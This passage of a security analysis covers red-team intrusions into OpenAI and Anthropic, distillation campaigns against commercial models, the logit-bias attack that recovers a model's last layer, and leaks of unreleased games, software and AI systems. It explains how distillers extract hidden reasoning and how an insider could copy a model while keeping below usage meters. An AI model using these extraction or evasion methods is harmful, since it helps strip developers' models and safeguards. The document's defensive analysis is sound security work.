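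Such limits are reasonable because a company can't freely invite strangers to attack computers that belong to somebody else. But criminals will not respect the limits, and both intrusions began in software from outside suppliers. If bounty hunters can't test suppliers' systems, they may never test the easiest way in. An AI company could fix this by asking its suppliers to agree to joint tests, at least where a supplier's system shares a login with the company or has access to its messages.

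### What stopped each intrusion

Hacktron stopped voluntarily. It had submitted a report that morning, and once it had proof of access, it also contacted friends at OpenAI to make sure somebody noticed. Its timeline doesn't show OpenAI cutting the team off at any point. OpenAI may have detected something without telling the researchers, but there is no public evidence that its monitoring detected outsiders in its employees' accounts. OpenAI repaired the flaw quickly, in 14 hours, but the repair depended on somebody reporting it.

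Anthropic seems to have done better at detection. "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us", a spokesperson said in a statement that Tangermann quotes, adding that Anthropic shut off the access "the same day". It isn't clear whether this means the day of the first alert or the day of the report. The word "some" also implies that the monitoring didn't flag other activity. The agents had already reached salaries and Slack messages before Anthropic ended their access.

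Anthropic's own software also held up, if its account is right. Several days of direct attempts failed, and the business tools that were eventually breached didn't lead to the code or the weights. At OpenAI, by contrast, a public forum gave access to the accounts, which gave access to the code. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws Cathedral discovered, but that finding depends on the same monitoring that flagged only part of Cathedral's activity.

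The two cases don't prove that Anthropic is safer than OpenAI. The teams had different skills and tried different routes, and each stopped when it had enough to report.

### Should frontier work run on ordinary business software?

In September 2026, a month before the Cathedral story, Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. Coxon called the company's handling of dangerous AI irresponsible, partly because it relied on conventional business software. According to 凤凰网, Coxon argued on X that such technology should not start out in a private company's Slack.

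Cathedral's result supports part of this, since the agents broke into tools Anthropic had purchased but not into its own systems. A developer could respond by moving its frontier research onto a separate system, with its own chat, documents and logins and no connection to the sales department. An intruder who broke into the payroll software would then find nothing about the next model.

But software that a company builds itself isn't always safer. OpenAI controls its own sign-in service, and the misconfiguration there let researchers use a forum bug to reach its code. A private chat program would also rely on many of the same parts as a commercial one. rootxharsh and colleagues found the image software behind the forum bug in Slack, Meta, GitHub Enterprise and several popular tools for building websites. The image software's developers had changed the faulty code a year earlier, but the forum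 still used a version without the fix. A company that built its own chat program would probably still want it to display pictures, and would have to keep track of such fixes itself.

Separation also slows work, which may tempt people to get around it. If researchers can't discuss a result with a colleague in another department, some will use their phones instead. Separation also doesn't stop an insider who is already in the room. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee accused of planting recording devices in an executive conference room.

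The largest drawback of restricting connections may be that AI tools become less useful. A coding agent that can't reach the code isn't much use. The GitHub connection that made one OpenAI employee's account so valuable to an intruder also made Codex valuable to that employee. A complete ban on such connections would give up much of the benefit of having the model.

Companies can limit connections without banning the software. Suppose an AI company uses 40 outside tools, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of a serious break-in. If every tool can read the research team's messages, the chance that an intruder reaches those messages in a given year is about 33%. If only five tools can read them, it falls to about 5%. The company still has all 40 tools, and the sales team may not notice the difference. (The real chances are unknown, and one flaw in a shared component could affect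 many tools at once.)

Anthropic went some way in this direction in its response to Cathedral. It disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed a repair, then turned it back on. The public accounts don't cover whether it also reduced what the tools can access, which would matter more the next time one of them has a flaw.

Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI's strongest models continually search its systems for accounts with too much power and for places where one system trusts another by mistake, so that the company can find these flaws before intruders do. What Hacktron found in OpenAI's sign-in service fits the second description. Models also do the first review of almost all the company's initial security alerts. Attackers can run similar searches, as both research teams did, but OpenAI can give its models the source code and configuration files that an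 outsider has to guess at.

Coxon's objection is harder to answer for the few conversations that would reveal an unreleased model's address, its weaknesses or how the company trained it. Few people need to read them, so a separate system for them would cost much less than one for the whole company. That system would also have to include the connected agents, because a private research chat offers little protection if an employee's ordinary ChatGPT account can search it.

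## How much of a model an insider could copy by querying it

Hacktron and Cathedral stopped once they had proof of access. Copying a model would require longer access, because distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) usually takes a lot of outputs. There seems to be no published measurement of how much of a model an employee could copy this way. The nearest evidence comes from cases of companies accused of distilling models from outside, through public APIs, and from experiments on how much a weaker model learns from a given number of examples.

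### Copying through public APIs

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of them, mostly to copy Claude's skill at coding and agentic tool use. Moonshot AI made over 3.4 million, on coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek made about 150,000, including some in which Claude graded answers against a rubric, producing grades that could be used to train a DeepSeek model by reinforcement learning.

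Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Distillers evidently care a good deal about having the newest model, and an employee could offer them one that hasn't been released.

Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported on a letter in which Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a later, larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which wouldn't look odd for an ordinary customer, so counting each account's use separately would probably have missed the campaign. Anthropic says it also looks for coordination between accounts. In DeepSeek's case, the signs included shared payment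 methods and synchronized traffic.

In September, three US security agencies published an advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies say that Z.AI alone took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly drew on 18 American models. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development.

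### How much does distillation explain?

The agencies call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) cites a US official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

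In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House adviser Michael Kratsios argues that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. This is somewhat at odds with the official's view that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have nearly caught up, which implies that distillation works rather well.

The public evidence can't settle this, because a count of exchanges shows how much material a company collected but not how much its model improved. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the material, which only the accused companies could do properly. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that those limits don't work.

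The evidence better supports the weaker claim that distillation is worth a lot of effort. Companies probably wouldn't keep up campaigns of millions of exchanges if they got nothing from them.

### How distillation works

In distillation, the stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. Suppose a company wants its student to get better at fixing faulty programs. It collects several thousand faulty programs and sends each one to the teacher, which returns its reasoning and a corrected version. The company runs the corrected programs, throws away those that still fail, and trains the student on the rest.

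In training, the student sees the question and part of the teacher's answer, and predicts the next token. The training software compares this prediction with the token the teacher actually wrote and adjusts the student's weights to make that token more likely next time. For a question x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, it tries to make this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log q(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

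Here q is the probability the student gave to the teacher's token. That token adds about 2.3 to the sum if q is 0.1, but only about 0.1 if q is 0.9. After many examples, the student tends to approach a new faulty program the way the teacher would.

The student never receives the teacher's weights, so it can have a different size and design. It can learn more from each example if the teacher's endpoint returns probabilities as well as text. For example, where the teacher wrote "list", the probabilities might show that it gave "list" 60% and "array" 35%, so the student can learn that both are reasonable.

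Besides supplying answers to copy, a teacher model can also help train a student through reinforcement learning, by writing the tasks, scoring the student's attempts or both. Anthropic says that some distillers generate tens of thousands of these tasks. In such cases, a count of copied answers would understate how much the student had gained.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is reusing the result of one expensive query. The company pays once for the answer to a hard question and can then train several student models on it.

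### How many examples does it take?

Copying some of a model's ability can take surprisingly few of its answers. In early 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues published *s1*, an experiment in which they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that anyone can download, on only 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. Before training, the Alibaba model solved 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students. After training, it solved 15, even before the team added a method for making it think longer.

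The 1,000 examples came from a pool of about 59,000, which the team had filtered for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on the whole pool gave 16 correct answers instead of 15. Most of the benefit evidently came from a small, well-chosen part. (The filtering also means that someone who wants 1,000 good examples may have to collect many more.)

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University worked on a similar scale. Reuters reports that for a November 2024 paper they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and made 10,750 bilingual examples to train a larger Qwen model.

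More data helps when the student has more to learn. In early 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its own reasoning model R1, to train six smaller models. The 32-billion-parameter student solved about 73% of the AIME 2024 problems on average. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size by trial and error, without a teacher, and it solved 47%. Later that year, Guha, Marten and colleagues used 1.2 million examples in *OpenThoughts* to train a much smaller student, which scored 53% on the 2025 contest. They also found that a stronger model isn't always a better teacher. Their best results came from using QwQ-32B as the teacher, even though R1 scored higher on the tests.

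By 2026 researchers were distilling more than answers to exam questions. Reuters describes a February paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan in which GPT-4o wrote plans for teams of AI agents, so that a smaller model could learn to organize them. MiniMax and Moonshot collected far more from Claude than any of these experiments used, and Anthropic says they also concentrated on agents, tools and coding. They may have collected more because these skills take more examples to learn than contest mathematics does, or because they wanted to copy more things at once.

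### What the copy lacks

The student model in *s1* had already learned a great deal of mathematics in its own training, and the 1,000 examples seem mainly to have trained it to reason at greater length before answering. A student without that knowledge would have gained much less, so the result doesn't show that 1,000 answers are enough to copy a model. The tests covered only mathematics and science, so they give little evidence of whether the student matched Gemini at anything else.

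A copied model can seem more capable than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on answers from ChatGPT. People who compared the answers often rated the copies about as good as the original. More careful tests showed that the copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but gained little or nothing on tasks that the examples didn't cover well. The models were weak by today's standards and the examples lacked long reasoning, so copying probably works better now than the study found, but a copy's style is still a poor guide to its ability.

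Reuters also reports that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. A student model usually has less capacity than its teacher, and it learns only from the teacher's answers to the questions somebody asked. It is also unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, as Anthropic points out, because the company collecting the examples has little reason to copy the refusals.

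Even a partial copy of an unreleased model may be a serious loss. If the model is unusually good at finding flaws in operating systems, a thief who copied only that skill would have most of what made the model dangerous. No public experiment seems to show how many examples copying the skill would take, or whether a student model much weaker than Claude Mythos Preview could learn it at all.

### Calculating part of a model from its scores

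Distillation produces an imitation of a model, but another form of capability extraction recovers some of the model's actual weights from its outputs. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), using models that OpenAI was selling at the time.

Before a language model chooses its next token, it gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. It calculates these scores in its last layer. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of h numbers called the hidden vector, g. The last layer multiplies this by a table of weights, W, to produce l scores, one for each token:

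z = Wg

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. In LLaMA 65B, an early model from Meta, l is 32,000 and h is 8,192, so only 8,192 numbers determine all 32,000 scores.

A tiny model shows why this gives something away. Let the vocabulary have four tokens and the hidden vector two numbers, a and b. The last layer calculates the four scores as a, b, a + b and 2a + b. Three prompts might produce these results:

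| Hidden vector (a, b) | Scores |
|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 7 |
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| (4, 3) | 4, 3, 7, 11 |

An outsider sees only the scores. The third row is the sum of the first two, and any further row will also be a mixture of them, so the outsider can tell that two numbers lie behind the four scores and that h is 2. The same method works for a real model. Stacking the scores from n prompts gives a table Q = WH, where H contains the hidden vectors. The rank of Q, which is the smallest number of rows that can be mixed to produce all the others, can't be greater than h. Once n is larger than h, the rank almost always equals h.

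The scores a model returns contain rounding errors, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which sorts the patterns in a table by size. Rounding creates patterns far smaller than the real ones, so the sizes drop sharply after the last real pattern. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden vector of 2,048 numbers, the drop came after the 2,047th pattern.

The same calculation also reveals the last layer, W, except for an unknown linear transformation. It produces the table WG, where G is an h-by-h table. The outsider can't determine G because (WG)(G⁻¹g) = Wg, so a model with last layer WG and hidden vectors G⁻¹g would give exactly the same scores.

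No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the scores, but many returned probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the score of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. A customer could combine these features to reconstruct the full list. The team recovered the last layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, which have hidden vectors of 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, for under $20. They also found the size of the hidden vector in two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but kept the sizes secret at OpenAI's request. They estimated that recovering the whole last layer of one version would cost about $2,000.

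After Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the attack, both companies changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. One defence in the paper is to forbid requests that use both features at once, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing logit bias altogether would be safer, but some customers use it for legitimate purposes, such as keeping an answer to a required format.

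The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, it has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers and no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. On the public evidence, distillation therefore seems the more serious threat.

However, the fixes apply to the public APIs, and a company's own researchers often need the scores for their work. vLLM, the serving software from the earlier section on open servers, supports both probabilities and logit bias, so an improvised server may still offer what OpenAI and Google restricted for the public. An outsider with a stolen login could use these features to estimate the size of an unreleased model, though an employee could probably learn it by asking a colleague.

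### What one researcher's budget could buy

How many examples could an employee collect in a day without using the model more than colleagues do? If B is the daily spend, p the price per token and L the number of tokens in each example, the number of examples is:

N = B / (pL)

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure for B. In October, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at API list prices. If output tokens cost $25 per million and each example is 10,000 tokens long, which allows for some lengthy reasoning, an example costs 25 cents and $2,400 buys 9,600 of them.

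The result depends heavily on the price, and an unreleased model has no list price. N rises to 24,000 at $10 per million tokens, and falls to 4,800 at $50 and 2,400 at $100. Anyone who knows what a company would charge can put that price into the formula.

At the $25 price, 9,600 examples a day is an upper bound for that budget because it assumes that all the money goes on output the insider can keep. In ordinary agent work, most of the money goes on input. DoiT, a cloud services company, cites an analysis of a typical coding session in which the agent reads about a million tokens and writes 40,000. Input accounts for about 85% of the cost because the model rereads its earlier work at every step. If only 15% of the $2,400 goes on output, the insider gets 1,440 examples a day, or about 170 output tokens a second averaged over 24 hours, which isn't far from the 100 assumed in earlier sections.

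Other factors reduce the number further. Some answers will be wrong or repetitive. Customers pay for a model's hidden reasoning as output even when they can't see it, and an insider might not see it either. An employee who spends the whole budget on copying also gets no work done, and a manager may notice that before the security team notices the copying.

The next table compares both daily rates with the collections described above. Exchanges in the campaigns were probably shorter than 10,000 tokens, so the times in the campaign rows are rough and probably too long.

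| Collection | Size | Time at 9,600 a day | Time at 1,440 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples for *s1* | 1,000 | 2.5 hours | 17 hours |
| o1 answers selected in Shanghai | 5,000 | 13 hours | 3.5 days |
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude | 150,000 | 16 days | 3.4 months |
| Examples for R1's students | 800,000 | 12 weeks | 1.5 years |
| Moonshot's exchanges | 3.4 million | 1 year | 6.5 years |
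| Alibaba-linked exchanges | 28.8 million | 8 years | 55 years |

One insider could therefore collect enough data for a small, focused experiment in about a day, but could not carry out a campaign like the one Anthropic attributes to Alibaba with a single ordinary account. The cases in between are the worrying ones, because within a few months an insider could build a collection as large as DeepSeek's.

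The bound also applies only to a median budget. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the top tenth of its researchers used more than $7,000 a day in mid-August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. At 25 cents an example, $23,000 would buy 92,000 examples.

Long tasks favour the defender because an insider can collect fewer examples on the same budget. If demonstrating a skill takes a whole coding session of 40,000 output tokens, and input makes up 85% of the cost, each session costs about $6.67 and the median budget buys 360 sessions a day.

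### What a meter can catch

A simple limit on tokens has to allow for the heaviest legitimate users. A limit of $2,400 a day would have restricted about half of OpenAI's researchers in October. It would also have gone out of date quickly, since median daily use in mid-August was only a little over $600. Running many requests at once is no longer a useful warning sign either. The Rundown AI reports that more than two thirds of the researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

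The content of the requests is more revealing. Anthropic lists three signs of distillation: a huge volume of requests in a few areas, prompts with a repetitive structure, and subjects that match what is most valuable for training a model. Thousands of close variants of such a prompt from one account are harder to explain than a single prompt, which may look harmless.

Unauthorised copying by distillation may in one respect be harder to detect inside a company than outside, because the company's own staff also distil models for approved projects. Anthropic says that frontier developers routinely do this to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A detector that works well on public traffic would flag these projects too. The company could keep a list of approved distillation jobs, with the model, owner and expected volume of each, so that an unlisted job would stand out.

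In most other ways the company has the advantage. A distiller on the public API can replace a banned account with a new one, and Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. An employee normally has one account, in their real name, and a manager who knows what they are supposed to be working on. False alarms are also easier to handle inside a company. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest users each week, a company with 2,000 users can ask each of the 20 people flagged about their activity, but a public service with 10 million users would have 100,000 flags to review.

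Meters should total the use of each model separately, over months as well as days. Otherwise a collection the size of DeepSeek's could build up while every daily total looked normal. A small collection is still hard to detect by volume. At roughly four characters per token, 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens come to about 40 megabytes. A limit on outgoing data that would stop a thief from copying a large model's weights would let a file that small through. Checking where model outputs go would help more, especially when a program saves large numbers of them somewhere unrelated to its project.

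Nobody seems to have published how often such detectors catch an insider, or how often they accuse an honest one. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers can often defeat systems for detecting malicious queries. A company would need to test its own detector with staged copying attempts before relying on it.

### Hiding the reasoning

Many developers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, partly to make distillation harder. *s1* suggests why this should help, since its 1,000 examples contained the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. Answers alone don't show the student the steps needed to reach them.

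Distillers also try to recover a model's hidden reasoning. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, and The Next Web reports that the US advisory describes the same practice. The reconstruction may differ from the reasoning the model used, and it isn't clear how much worse it is for training. Anthropic now has a detector for such requests.

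Showing customers only a summary of a model's reasoning makes the model harder to copy, but this protection may be missing inside the company. Researchers who study how a model thinks, or who check whether its reasoning hides something, need to see the full reasoning. If everyone who can use the model can also see it, an insider can collect better examples than any customer. A company could avoid this by giving most staff the customer summary and requiring separate permission to see the full reasoning. This would mainly inconvenience engineers trying to work out why an agent did something strange, who may well need the full reasoning for an afternoon.

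### Marking and altering the answers

Watermarking a model's output can help prove copying afterwards, though it doesn't prevent it. At each step as the model writes, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two groups of tokens and makes one group slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count how often the favoured tokens appear and calculate whether chance could explain the result.

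A watermark can survive distillation. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues trained a student model on watermarked answers and found that it had picked up a faint preference for the tokens the watermark favors. They could detect this preference even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false positive. The test works better the more access the investigator has to the suspected model, and best when the copier publishes the weights.

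A company could in principle give each employee a different key, so that a copy could be traced to the account it came from. That would be useful evidence, but if the account had been stolen, it would identify the victim. Marking also has drawbacks. It changes which words the model chooses, and it works poorly where there is little choice, as in short answers and much computer code, even though code is among the things distillers want most.

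Anti-distillation methods go further and try to make the answers bad for training. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani, Trockman and colleagues used a small stand-in for the student (the copy) to estimate which tokens would make a student perform worse if it trained on them. They then made the teacher (the model being copied) slightly more likely to choose those tokens in its reasoning. Students trained on this output did considerably worse than students trained on ordinary output. The method needs extra computation for every token, and the stronger the effect, the more it lowers the teacher's accuracy.

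The US advisory similarly recommends that providers quietly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. The objection is stronger inside an AI company. A researcher given secretly altered answers might spend weeks investigating a fault that didn't exist, or draw a false conclusion about whether the model is safe. Secret alteration seems a poor choice for staff, because the security team can suspend the account and talk to its owner instead.

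Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make outputs less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. It gives no test results.

### Has an employee done this?

There seems to be no publicly known case of an employee copying an unreleased model by distilling it. The February report, the letter about Alibaba and the September advisory all concern outsiders who used commercial services. Just Security describes an earlier case, also involving outsiders, in which Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024.

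The lack of a public case isn't strong evidence that no insider has copied a model this way. An outside campaign of 28.8 million exchanges is hard to miss, but an insider might need only a few thousand answers, and a company that caught one could dismiss the person without telling anyone. The best-known criminal case about AI secrets involved stolen files rather than model answers. In 2024 the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems.

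## Leaks of unreleased games, software and AI systems

There is no public case of an employee copying an unreleased AI model by querying it, but unreleased games, operating systems and phone software have leaked many times. Some of those leaks led to court cases that revealed details companies usually keep private. Two AI systems also leaked in 2024, one as a service and the other as a file.

### Grand Theft Auto VI

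In September 2022 a 17-year-old hacker, Arion Kurtaj, got into the internal Slack of Rockstar Games while the studio was making Grand Theft Auto VI. He stole and leaked 90 clips of the unfinished game, nearly an hour of footage, and tried to extort the company. According to Inquisitr's *GTA VI hacker Arion Kurtaj gets seven years but is freed* (2026), Kurtaj belonged to the hacking group Lapsus$ and was on bail, staying in a Travelodge for his protection because rival hackers had threatened him over his stolen Bitcoin. Police had confiscated his computer, so he used an Amazon Fire Stick plugged into the hotel television, with a Bluetooth keyboard and mouse.

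Reports of the sentencing don't explain how Kurtaj got past Slack's login or how police connected him to the hack. It seems he didn't need a Rockstar computer to get in. He was presumably easier to catch than most hackers, since police already knew his name and where he was staying.

GamesRadar+'s *The GTA 6 leak cost Rockstar $5 million* reports that Rockstar told a UK court the leak had cost it $5 million and taken thousands of hours of staff time. Psychiatrists had found Kurtaj unfit to stand trial, and in December 2023 the court sent him to a secure hospital indefinitely. *‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ hacker sentenced to seven years* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kurtaj pleaded guilty to six offences in November 2026. A judge sentenced him to seven years on 23 November and released him the same day because of the time he had already spent in hospital and prison.

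Rockstar had released the game four days earlier. Rockstar Games' *Grand Theft Auto VI Shatters Entertainment Box Office Records* (2026) reports first-day retail sales of $3.79 billion, so the $5 million is about 0.13% of that day's sales. The game clearly sold well despite the leak, though nobody can tell whether it would have sold even better without it.

It also survived another leak in August 2026, when a person or group using the name CyberLeek posted more footage and the game's entire map. TechRadar's *More GTA 6 leaks reveal new gameplay and the entire map* reports that the leaker threatened to continue unless Rockstar apologised for its decisions about selling the game on disc. Push Square's *GTA 6 Gameplay Leaker Has an Actual Build of the Game* (2026) concluded that the leaker had a build (a working version of the game), not just recordings.

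Rockstar's parent company, Take-Two, subpoenaed Microsoft and Discord for information that might identify the leaker, according to GamesRadar+'s *To "obtain the identity" of GTA 6 leaker, Rockstar parent Take-Two subpoenas*. The search was still going on in early September, when GAMINGbible's *GTA 6 gamers given 'I told you so' warning* (2026) appeared. It isn't clear how the leaker got the build.

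### Insomniac's files

In December 2023 a ransomware gang called Rhysida stole files from Insomniac Games, the Sony studio that makes the Spider-Man games, and demanded $2 million. Axios' *Hackers leak game plans in Insomniac Games breach* (2023) reports that Insomniac refused to pay and the gang published 1.67 terabytes, or more than 1.3 million files. Cyber Daily's *Snikt! Rhysida dumps more than a terabyte of Insomniac Games’ internal data* (2023) says this was 98% of the stolen data and went online minutes after the ransom deadline. The gang claimed to have sold the rest.

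The leaked Insomniac files included a playable build of Marvel's Wolverine, which was years from release. They also showed that Spider-Man 2 had a budget of $300 million, according to TweakTown's *Insomniac on illegal ransomware hack and content leaks*. The leak may have harmed employees most, since it included passport information, employment documents, Slack messages and the contents of individual employees' computers, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Hackers share over 1.6 terabytes of Insomniac data, including employee personal information*.

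It isn't publicly clear how Rhysida got in. The gang put its own name on the leak, so Insomniac knew which group was responsible, but no arrest for this attack seems to be public. Insomniac doesn't appear to have published a figure for the damage. It said work on Wolverine would continue as planned (LeBlanc, 2023, *Insomniac Addresses Ransomware Hack, Marvel's Wolverine Development Will Continue As Planned*).

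### A Microsoft employee with a grievance

Alex Kibkalo had worked at Microsoft for seven years, as a software architect in Lebanon and Russia, when he received a poor performance review in 2012. ITPro's *Windows 8 trade secrets leaker given three-month jail term* reports that he threatened to resign unless Microsoft changed the review. When Microsoft refused, he uploaded confidential software to his personal account on SkyDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage service, and leaked it to a blogger in France.

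CIO dates the leaks to July and August 2012. They included updates for Windows RT, a then-unreleased version of Windows for tablets. Kibkalo also gave the blogger internal code for building the systems that check Windows product keys, which were Microsoft's main protection against piracy.

According to PhoneArena's *Former Microsoft employee recently arrested for leaking Windows data, pleads guilty*, the blogger accidentally exposed Kibkalo by trying to find out whether the code was genuine, a question that reached a Microsoft executive. Microsoft then secretly searched the blogger's Hotmail account, which it could do because it ran Hotmail, and traced the leak to Kibkalo. TechSpot wrote that the company had gone "a bit too far". The FBI arrested Kibkalo in March 2014, about 19 months after the last leak.

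No total for the harm has been published, though iTnews' *Microsoft leaker sentenced to three months in jail* reports that the blogger sold Windows Server activation keys on eBay. Kibkalo pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets and was sentenced to three months in prison, most of which he had already served, and then deportation to Russia. SecurityWeek's *Former Microsoft Worker Sent to Prison for Theft of Trade Secrets* says he had agreed to pay Microsoft $22,500, but The Register's *Windows 8 leaker gets three months, booted back to Russia* (2014) notes that the final judgment did not order this payment.

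### An engineer's iPhone

The leak of iOS 26, the version of the iPhone operating system that Apple announced in June 2025, may not have involved copying any files. In a lawsuit, Apple alleges that Michael Ramacciotti secretly got into a development iPhone belonging to one of its engineers, Ethan Lipnik, and used FaceTime to show it to Jon Prosser, who runs a YouTube channel about technology. Prosser published recreated images of the new design, called Liquid Glass, months before Apple announced it.

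Prosser had published the images on his own channel, so Apple only needed to find their source. Its investigators have since examined at least one of Ramacciotti's devices, according to 9to5Mac. Apple also fired Lipnik, even though its complaint describes the access to the phone as secret.

Apple sued both men in July 2025 for misappropriating trade secrets and for computer fraud. Prosser missed the deadline to respond, and in October the court entered a default against him, so he lost the right to contest the claims. He later hired a lawyer and promised to hand over documents. Apple then joined him in asking the court to undo the default (MacRumors, *Apple Agrees to Let Jon Prosser Formally Contest iOS 26 Leak Lawsuit*, 2026). The judge agreed in June 2026 (9to5Mac, *Judge agrees to set aside default entered against Jon Prosser*), and Prosser has now answered the complaint (PhoneArena, *FPT's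 Prosser finally responds to Apple's lawsuit*).

No court has yet decided whether Apple's account is true or what the leak cost. AppleInsider reports that Apple wants a jury to set the damages and the court to forbid further disclosures.

If Apple is right, this leak is the closest of the four to someone borrowing an employee's access to a model. A visitor who picks up an unlocked work laptop can read a chat window as easily as Ramacciotti could allegedly show a phone to a camera, and can also type questions to the model.

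### Sora and Mistral's leaked model

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, opened it to the public before OpenAI released it. *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) describes an open letter to "corporate AI overlords" on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The artists accused OpenAI of exploiting them.

According to Digital Trends, the protesting testers built a web page that used their own authentication tokens to send visitors' requests to OpenAI. They didn't have a copy of Sora itself. Anyone could type a description and receive a video of up to ten seconds. Videomaker's *OpenAI Sora video generator leaked by unhappy testers* reports that the page worked for about three hours, until OpenAI shut off access for all the artists in the programme. Testers who had nothing to do with the protest therefore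 lost their access too. OpenAI may have done this as a precaution, or it may not have known at first whose tokens the page was using.

OpenAI rejected the accusation. In The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), the company said that taking part was voluntary and that testers only had to use the tool responsibly and not share confidential details.

The French company Mistral had permanently lost control of a model ten months earlier, in January 2024, when Miqu-1-70B appeared on the forum 4chan. People wondered whether Mistral had leaked it deliberately for publicity. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said publicly that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access was responsible. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, he explained that it was an old model, which Mistral had retrained to start working with a few selected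 customers. Someone had quantised the leaked copy, storing its weights less precisely to make the file smaller.

The Decoder reports that in most early tests by users, Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had openly released, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. People soon began building on it. Hugging Face's *Senku 70B Full GGUF* offers a version that a user had trained further and merged with the leaked weights. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, users argued about whether the site should remove Miqu. One thought that Mistral didn't seem to care and that it was too late to take the model back.

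### Marked copies and planted details

Companies that share unreleased software can make each copy slightly different, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the person who received it. Spies use the same method with documents, where it is often called a canary trap.

Suppose a game studio has four testers. It changes two details of a street scene that nobody would think to check:

| Tester | Café awning | Station clock |
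|---|---|---|
| Ana | Red | 10:15 |
| Ben | Red | 10:20 |
| Chloe | Green | 10:15 |
| Dev | Green | 10:20 |

A leaked video showing a green awning and a clock at 10:20 came from Dev's copy. Each further detail with two versions doubles the number of copies the studio can tell apart, so 11 details are enough for 2,048 testers. A short clip might not show all 11, and if it shows only six, 32 testers could still be the source.

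A studio can avoid this problem by hiding a faint pattern across the whole picture, so that even a short clip contains it. The pattern may disappear if the leaker films the screen with a phone, compresses the video heavily or redraws what it shows. Prosser's recreated images would probably have lost the pattern, but they might have kept a planted detail such as a deliberately misplaced button. Planted details also fail if two testers compare their copies and cover up whatever differs.

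Even a perfect mark identifies only a copy. If someone steals Dev's build, the awning and the clock will point to Dev.

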